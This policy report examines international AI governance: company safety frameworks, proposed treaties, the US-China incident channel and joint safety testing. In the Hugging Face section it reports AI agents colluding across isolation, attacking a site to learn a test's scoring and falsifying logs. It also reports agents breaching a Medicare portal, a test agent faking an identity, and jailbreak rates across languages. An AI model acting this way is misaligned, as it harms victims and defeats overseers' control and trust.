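SaferAI's researchers scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0% if it did not mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed the results for consistency.

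Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that mature industries took decades to reach, which helps explain the low scores. A more useful comparison is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. Companies could therefore make much stronger promises now.

Companies did better on public disclosure than on most other subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, while five others scored 50% for listing the risks they cover and promising some documentation. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it named the capabilities it tracks but did not commit to publishing its risk assessments. On a separate set of criteria for sharing test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest score was zero.

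Anthropic and G42 scored highest on sharing information with governments and other companies, followed by Amazon at 75% and Google DeepMind at 50%, while OpenAI scored 10%. Even the best promises mainly benefit the company's home government. Anthropic committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second security level, and G42 offered more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic also promised to tell organisations such as AI safety institutes, possibly including foreign ones, about worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. A country without an institute would depend on others to pass the warning on.

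None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion. A foreign government should therefore be cautious about claims that independent experts tested a model, unless the experts published their own account.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ a lot from what they do. OpenAI's 10% came from a vague passage about working with governments, yet the company gave British testers access to unreleased safeguards. xAI scored 75% for public disclosure, but it released Grok 4 without a model report despite committing to share evaluation results. The study also discloses a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This may have biased the scores, or G42 may have done well because SaferAI knew what a good framework should contain.

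Companies can also revise their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the study had scored, and the researchers found that some earlier revisions by developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. A government could therefore make plans that rely on a company's promise to warn it, and the company could later drop that promise.

### Proposals that would make refusal costly

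A company that leaves a voluntary scheme loses some reputation, but its government loses almost nothing. Two of the three proposals in the table would change that by making trade depend on participation. The third relies on the value of the information as the incentive to participate.

| Proposal | What states or companies report | Who receives it | What a state gains by joining | What happens if it refuses |
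|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international AI agency, with an agreement on chips | Companies report training runs, security, data centres and test results to their government, which shows that its oversight works | The home government, then the agency | Advanced chips, and a share in research and the benefits of AI | It may not import the most advanced chips |
| Certification of countries | Governments show that their laws and regulators meet an international standard | An international certifying body | Continued trade in goods made with AI | Members ban those goods and may withhold specialised hardware |
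| Reporting on the nuclear model | Participants disclose the capabilities of advanced models and safety incidents | Other participants, within a framework such as the United Nations | Early warnings, joint assessments and shared testing tools | No penalty |

### An AI agency backed by chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency built on national rules. Each government would require its companies to give notice of frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. These duties could become stricter as AI became more dangerous. For instance, companies that at first only had to give notice of a training run could later have to assess its risks, and eventually to get official approval for it.

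An International AI Agency would then bring the national systems into line with one another and monitor them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Belfield sets out five phases:

1. Governments run their first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop the network of AI safety institutes.
3. They agree on safeguards through the series of AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply.
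5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The early phases of the gradual approach, such as two institutes learning to test models together, are useful even if later phases, such as data centre inspections, never happen. But governments can stop at the easy phases and still claim to be making progress.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to continue, because only those whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry of owners. Later steps would be to track chips as they changed hands, audit a random selection and add security features to the hardware. A country that refused to join could still write software and use older chips, but it would struggle to train a frontier model.

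Chips are a promising means of pressure because so few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. He adds that the plan could fail if frontier AI stops needing huge concentrations of computing. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, or spread the training over many small sites, a country outside the agreement would lose much less.

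Governments have since made progress on the first two phases through their AI safety institutes. But the US federal government has dropped a requirement that the proposal partly relied on, which made companies report their largest training runs. The EU now has such a requirement, so it would be a better starting point than the US for the national rules Belfield had in mind.

The threat to withhold chips would also affect countries very unequally. A small country with no chip industry would have to join or give up frontier AI. The United States would be hard to punish because its companies design most of the advanced chips. China has the most to gain from a reliable supply, so the agreement could give it a strong reason to accept monitoring, but only if the US agreed to sell it advanced chips once it was certified. The US now restricts those sales to protect its lead, and certification would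 offer China little as long as the restrictions depend on rivalry rather than on how well China regulates AI.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or AI projects, against common standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those countries.

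Under this arrangement, a government would report on itself and would have to show that it had suitable laws, competent regulators and a record of enforcing the rules. The certifying body would not need to read every model report, so companies' secrets could stay with their home regulator. This suits countries with different laws, because one could license developers and another could rely on audits and legal liability, provided both met the standard.

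The International Civil Aviation Organization sets aviation standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the US can restrict flights by airlines from a country whose supervision falls short. Similarly, the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. In both cases, a government has to satisfy outsiders that its oversight is good enough before its companies get easier access to a foreign market.

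Whether a country would join depends on how much of its trade is at stake. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year from exports that rely on AI, and it values the expense and lost freedom of meeting the standard at $8 billion a year. If certified countries buy a quarter of those exports, it would lose $5 billion by refusing, so it stays out. It joins if they buy more than 40%, because it would then lose more than $8 billion by refusing.

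The scheme therefore needs some large markets to join at the start, when it is hardest to get them. Early members would have to give up useful imports while the threat of a ban was still too weak to persuade anyone else to join. The EU might be able to start alone, because many companies already accept its rules to sell there. But the US and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, would then be outside the club, and either could retaliate against a ban on its goods.

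Defining the banned goods is another problem. Almost every car, medicine and piece of clothing may soon involve AI at some point in its design or delivery. Banning all of them would amount to a general embargo, which few governments would risk over a weak AI regulator. Banning only direct access to AI models would be easier to enforce but would put much less pressure on a country that mainly exports cars.

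Certification could also encourage governments to look better than they are, for example by passing a strong law but giving the regulator too few staff to enforce it. To detect this, the certifying body would need to examine actual cases, including what the regulator did when a company broke the rules. That would require some of the confidential information that the scheme was supposed to keep within each country. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could still run a secret military project.

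### Reporting on the nuclear model

The World Internet Conference's 2025 report proposes relying less on penalties. It looks for lessons in nuclear safety, climate science, trade, health and transport. In nuclear safety, one convention requires countries to give immediate notice of an accident that may endanger others, and another sets out how they can ask for help.

A World Internet Conference report recommends an international AI monitoring network within a framework such as the United Nations. Participants would report safety incidents and disclose what their most advanced models can do. International teams would regularly test models and publish the results, and countries would develop shared testing tools. The report also recommends that major economies accept one another's test results for high-risk uses.

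The proposal has one political advantage over the other two. China favours an international system centred on the UN, and the group behind the report had leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The report also lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, though they may only have supplied material or comments, and their involvement does not commit the companies to anything. Still, asking Alibaba and MiniMax to make the first disclosures would be a fair test of the proposal, since neither had a published safety framework in SaferAI's study.

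The comparison with nuclear accidents has limits. Radiation crosses borders, so a country that hides an accident will probably be found out, but an AI model's new ability to attack electricity grids can go unnoticed inside a company for months. Reporting would therefore need a trigger that everyone had agreed on beforehand, such as a specific test result. The report does not define one, and it acknowledges that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions because AI's risks spread further and are harder to delimit.

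It also leaves open what happens to a country that receives warnings but never sends any. Cutting that country off completely would be unwise, because attackers could use an unprotected hospital there as a base for attacks elsewhere. Members could send urgent warnings to every country but keep detailed test results and technical help for those that report regularly. Governments would then have a reason to report even if no one could fine them for failing to.

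Governments have shown more interest in starting with small schemes. On 28 October 2026, at a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, and leave any larger institution for later.

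## How would governments warn each other about AI incidents?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other when an AI system causes serious trouble, much as members of a larger group would under Singapore's pilot. A warning helps the victim repair the damage, and between rivals it could also help prevent a conflict. If an AI agent in one country breaks into a power company in the other, the victim's government cannot easily tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A message within hours that a developer has lost control of the agent and is shutting it down could stop that government from retaliating.

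So far the channel is mostly an announcement. Public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The idea goes back to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, which led to talks in Geneva the following May. The US National Security Council said its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Four anonymous attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.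 The four were probably on the American side, so Chinese officials may remember the talks differently.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it would be. At the summit, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

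China and the United States disagree about when their AI talks began. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US administration described the talks planned for November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The disagreement is partly about who runs the channel. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September session, and preparations for the next one continued within the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By that account, the officials who negotiate tariffs also oversee the warnings.

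The American and Chinese presidents' September summit in Washington produced only narrow common ground on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it started. The next day, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported. The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry spoke instead of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI globally, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through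 inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

Bessent gave a fuller official account in a prepared speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but did not claim that China had agreed to this.

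The written record supports few of the larger claims that officials and the press made after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, claimed that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails". That claim needs confirmation from an official readout, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Trump told reporters the day after the meeting that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

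Bessent also said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. Bessent's description also leaves open what counts as involvement. Approving a whole operation might be enough, or a commander might have to confirm each strike, a question raised in the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

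UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December there were no public reports that it had taken place or produced any result. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The presidents have another chance to announce something at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The two militaries have made more progress. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on dangerous encounters met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because officials in Washington disagreed about it.

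### The steps between an incident and a warning

A warning has to pass through several parties before it reaches a foreign government, and it can stop at any of them. The table lists these steps and each country's rules for them.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the event | No federal rule; California makes large developers describe how they identify incidents but sets no standard | Network operators must monitor their networks and keep logs for at least six months; the rule does not deal with agents that act on other people's networks |
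| The developer tells its government | No federal duty; state laws with narrow definitions | Within hours for relatively serious cybersecurity incidents; no specific duty when a developer loses control of an AI system |
| An official decides that the event meets the threshold | No published threshold | No published threshold |
| The government notifies the other state | Agreed in principle, with no published deadline or contact office | Agreed in principle, with no published deadline or contact office |
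| The two sides exchange technical details | No published procedure | No published procedure |
| The recipient protects what it learns | No published agreement with China | No published agreement with the US; state-secrets law also limits what officials may send |

The first two steps are the most urgent, because a government cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. China is closer to having such a system for cyberattacks. A Chinese company may have four hours to report an intrusion, while California usually allows 15 days and does not have to tell the federal government. On paper, China could therefore be ready to send a warning long before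 the US. Neither country has a published deadline for warning the other.

Governments might warn each other only about very serious incidents. Before the September summit, the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Each government decides for itself what affects its national security, so an official who wanted to stay silent could nearly always find a reason. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators, could handle most other alerts.

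Both governments have to share technical details. The recipient of a warning needs to know how to recognise and block the agent's traffic, and the sender needs the victim's logs to work out what the agent did. Sharing these details also makes it harder for a state to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as the work of a runaway agent. If the state reports that the developer shut the agent down at noon, but the intrusions continue all afternoon, the victim has good reason to doubt the explanation.

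Someone also has to answer the warning. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that depends on ministers may fail in the same way when relations are at their worst. Staff on each side could at least be required to acknowledge every alert within an hour, whatever their ministers thought of it, and could practise with test messages, as Washington and Moscow do every hour on their own hotline.

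### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

In one of the clearest examples of a slow warning, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, and Australia received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The case did not involve China or any channel between governments.

The discovery came in August, so 44 to 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and 10 to 40 passed afterwards. Different rules would have shortened the two intervals.

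Most reporting laws affect only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. If OpenAI had been required to notify the Australian government within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the notice would have arrived between 4 August and 3 September, at least 47 days after the breach. The deadline would have helped, but the largest part of the delay would have remained.

To shorten the first interval, a rule would have to require developers to look for incidents. It could make them log every outside connection their agents make during training and testing, and review the unusual ones each week. In the best case, a weekly review and a 72-hour deadline could have got Australia its warning by 28 June. But agents make so many connections that software would have to do most of the sorting, and it could miss an intrusion that looked like ordinary browsing.

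A more modest rule would require a developer that discovers one breach to search its earlier records for others. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face earlier that month. If the rule had allowed two weeks to search earlier runs, the deadline would have been 3 August. OpenAI found the Medicare breach sometime in August, so the rule would have saved at most four weeks and possibly no time at all.

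Who must receive the notice also matters. No American law written for frontier AI required anyone to tell Australia. Under the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a report would have gone to Brussels, and no rules exist for passing a report from Sacramento or Washington to Australia. The fastest arrangement is for the developer to notify its own government and the victim's at the same time. Australia could require this of AI companies that do business there, much as American states apply their laws to developers elsewhere. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, which is one reason for a wider scheme like Singapore's.

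### How two treaties decide what to report

Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet Union had announced it. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Countries similarly revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to report SARS. The first known cases appeared in November 2002, but China didn't tell the World Health Organization about the outbreak until February 2003.

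| | Nuclear accident convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | A "yes" to at least two of four questions, or any case of a few listed diseases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Who receives it | States that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency itself | The WHO, which can inform other states |
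| What it contains | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely development and protective measures | Test results, numbers of cases and deaths, conditions affecting the spread, and measures taken |
| If a state stays silent | No special procedure | The WHO can use other sources and ask the state to respond within 24 hours |

The nuclear convention can briefly define which accidents countries must report because everyone knows roughly what a dangerous release of radiation is, and other countries can measure it. The state that had the accident still decides whether the release could matter to its neighbours. The convention doesn't require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they intend to do so. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military systems, since neither the US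 nor China is likely to promise to report on its own weapons.

The health regulations are a better model for the threshold because they have to cover diseases that nobody has seen before. The four questions are whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Officials can answer them without identifying the disease. An AI agreement could likewise define incidents by their effects, because a list of the kinds of model or attack that count would soon be out of date.

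The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO starts only after the state has assessed the event, so a government that never finished its assessment would never miss the deadline. The regulations partly address this by requiring countries to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. A well-run system should therefore notify the WHO within three days of hearing about an outbreak. An AI agreement would need both deadlines and a third for the developer, because company employees are usually the first to know about an AI incident.

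The US-China channel has no third party that could act on unofficial reports, as the WHO can. The two governments could get part of the same benefit by giving each other the right to ask about suspected incidents. If American officials saw an agent in a hospital's network that seemed to come from a Chinese company, they could ask the Chinese government whether it did and expect an answer within 24 hours. Governments would find it easier to ask such a question than to accuse each other of an attack, and easier to answer one than to admit to an incident unprompted.

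### Should an incident between two companies count?

The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for any threshold because both companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face, were American. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers around the world download. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

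Experts differ on what would trigger a warning through the US-China channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Read literally, that includes an American agent breaking into an American company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, and the Hugging Face breach would probably fall short of that.

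The health regulations' questions can be adapted to AI. The version below replaces the question about travel and trade with one about whether another government might mistake the event for an attack, because preventing such a mistake is one of the channel's main purposes.

| Question | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so? | Possibly, since it involved a government health data portal | Possibly, since many developers rely on the files there |
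| Did the AI system do something its developer had not expected? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the same thing happen in other countries? | Yes, and it had already crossed a border | Yes |
| Might another government take it for a deliberate attack? | Yes | Unlikely |

Requiring a notice whenever any two answers are "yes" would cover both events, but it would also cover too many minor faults. Almost any new fault in a widely used model would get a "yes" to the second and third questions, even a chatbot suddenly giving bad cooking advice. Officials who received a hundred such alerts a month would soon stop reading them. A better rule would require a "yes" to the question about harm and to at least one other. The Hugging Face breach would then require a notice only if possible harm is enough for a "yes" to the harm question.

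Governments should probably warn each other about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, and an intruder able to alter files there could harm users in many countries. The stronger reason is that the failure was in OpenAI's agents, which could have attacked any other site in the same way, so the danger to everyone else depended little on who owned the site.

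Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. That disclosure was enough for any foreign government that only needed to know that something had happened. A confidential notice could have added details missing from the public statement, such as the traces the agents left.

If OpenAI had sent those traces to other governments on 23 July, three days after connecting the attack to its agents, Australian officials could have searched their own systems for them. They might have found the June breach then, 49 days before the actual notice. This would have worked only if the agents behaved similarly in both cases, which is uncertain.

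### Fear of admitting fault or weakness

A government that sends a warning admits that a company under its supervision lost control of something. The other government could use that admission to demand compensation, justify sanctions or embarrass its rival. Warnings about disease carry a similar risk. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Under the International Health Regulations, countries should avoid restrictions that go further than necessary, but the WHO cannot force them to comply.

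An AI agreement could borrow from the international rules for investigating air accidents, under which the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The agreement could state that an incident notice is not an admission of liability and that neither government will use it as evidence in court or in a trade dispute. A government could still quietly act on what it learned, but it would be harder to do so openly.

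Keeping the warnings away from the trade negotiators would help even more. If the same officials handle AI incidents, tariffs and chip exports, a Chinese official who reports a failure gives the American side an argument for tighter controls just before the next round of bargaining. Technical offices could exchange the alerts instead, under a rule about who else may see them. China already has reason to worry about how its reports might be used, because the former US officials quoted by Chow recommended the talks partly to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

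The two countries might also send very different numbers of warnings. American companies run the most capable models, so the US could end up reporting most of the incidents. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that the US should approach AI diplomacy with clear eyes about its own interests. The newspaper also described a pattern in earlier negotiations, in which Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions. Washington could reasonably insist that both sides follow the same reporting threshold and deadline, but not that they send equal numbers of warnings. If China then sent few warnings in a year, it could mean either that little had gone wrong or that officials had hidden incidents.

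The fear of revealing weakness is easier to reduce, because an urgent alert needs very little detail. The sender can report that an agent is active, when it started, which kinds of system it is attacking, how to block it and whether the developer has stopped it. The sender doesn't have to explain how the agent got past its safeguards or what model it runs on, and can share those details later or keep them secret. The alert would still show that the agent was capable of the attack, but the victim would often learn that from its own logs.

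Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise, though he told VOA that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful, and said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. If so, the US and China could begin with the cases least embarrassing to either. A good first warning would be about an AI agent that a criminal gang had stolen or copied, since the government sending the warning would be reporting someone else's crime.

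## Can one country rely on another's safety tests?

If American testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, the British government must decide whether to act on their result or run the test again. Repeating the test takes time and requires access to the model, so accepting the American result would be much easier. But honest, competent testers can get different results from the same model, and a test designed for one country may not measure what another needs to know.

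### Three institutes, one model

The clearest comparison between national teams comes from a late 2024 trial described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The questions were unrelated to danger, because the aim was to compare testing methods.

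One set, GSM8K, contains school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Singapore's team still measured a score of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

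On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3. This time, no team had made an error. If the three governments had agreed to raise an alarm at a score of 80, only the American test would have triggered it.

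A test shows the least a model can do, since better prompts, better tools or more time might reveal more. Another country can therefore rely on a finding of danger more easily than on a finding of safety. If American testers have logs of a model taking over a simulated power station, British officials can check the logs and don't need to ask whether the Americans tried hard enough. If the model failed, the officials would need to know exactly what prompts, tools and time it was given.

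They would also need to know which version the Americans tested and whether its safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards off measures what a thief could do with a stolen copy, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user could get the model to do, so neither result can replace the other. An update to the model or its filters can also make the results out of date.

### The later joint exercises

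The institutes ran the trial as members of an international network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members later dropped "safety" from the network's name after a meeting in San Diego, when the UK also became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

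The network has published three joint exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the multilingual part of the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested AI agents.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
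| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | Privacy, copyright, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking |
| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
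| Result | Scores up to 9.4 points apart on the reading test | Acceptable answers: 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | Safe behaviour: about 46% for one model, 23% for the other |

The second exercise showed that an English test can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in other languages. Japan's institute tried to trick the two models into ignoring their instructions. The attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. A Japanese ministry that relied on an English-language result from the US would have badly underestimated the first model's vulnerability to these attacks in Japanese.

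Scoring caused further disagreement. The institutes used another AI model as a judge and had people check its decisions. On 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 41 of them. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A French reviewer and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer.

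Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One prompt treated copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An answer could therefore fail the test for helping a Canadian user do something legal.

In the hacking tests of the third exercise, the choice of test affected the results most. One model solved about 68% of the tasks in a set called Intercode but only about 11% in a harder set, Cybench. A government that received just one of these figures could badly misjudge the model's abilities. When the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, the same model's average Intercode score fell by about 39%. Changing the agent's prompt had no significant effect, although prompts had mattered a lot in the 2024 reading test. Testers can't easily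 predict which settings will matter, so they should record all of them.

Faulty test software can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of software or network faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while cautioning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In the English tests, the researchers noticed at least two such cases with one model and five with the other. A model might misbehave in a test because it thinks no one can get hurt, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching. A second institute repeating the test the same way would get the same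 misleading result, so their agreement would not show that the result was right.

Summaries can introduce mistakes too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of the same study, attributes the drop in performance at high randomness to one model, while the detailed results show it in the other. Officials who plan to act on a foreign test should therefore ask for the full report.

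### Access that depends on consent

Most of the models in these exercises had open weights, so any institute with enough computing power can download them and repeat the tests. For a closed model, a foreign institute needs the developer's permission. The British institute's work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased filters, for example, needed the companies' consent.

The public sees only part of what such testing finds. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, including test questions about weapons or hacking and details of how to get past a model's safeguards. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then do well on the test without being safer.

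The joint exercises also leave out which model got which score. A hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not tell from the published averages which one gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and which one 73.7%. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it makes the results much less useful to governments deciding about a particular model.

Even a willing company may be unable to give foreign testers access if its government objects. Unconfirmed reports in June 2026 described a suspension of foreign nationals' access to some Anthropic models. Such a rule would stop British officials from testing an American model unless it exempted them. A government that relies on this access should ask for a written exemption for named testers, or at least a promise that they can finish tests already under way. It should also collect results in stages, so that it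 still has some if access ends early.

Many advanced Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can study them without asking Beijing, but Chinese testers have no similar way to study closed American models. A reciprocal agreement on access would therefore give China more than it gave the US, which makes American consent less likely. This could change if China stopped releasing its best models openly. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that Chinese officials have already visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models.

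### Money and legal powers

Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the main American testing body, at $15 million and that of the British institute at almost $90 million. They also cite Stanford's count of notable AI models released in the previous year, with 59 from the US and one from the UK. If CAISI tested every notable American model, it would have about $250,000 for each. These are rough figures from an opinion article, but the sixfold difference in budgets suggests that the US may have more to gain from British testing than the UK has from American testing.

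The British institute also has few domestic companies to protect. An American official who reports that an American model is unsafe may damage an industry the government wants to promote. A British official has less reason to hesitate, but worries that the company might refuse access next time.

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. The European Commission can, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Its AI Office also has technical staff who can run such tests. The office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

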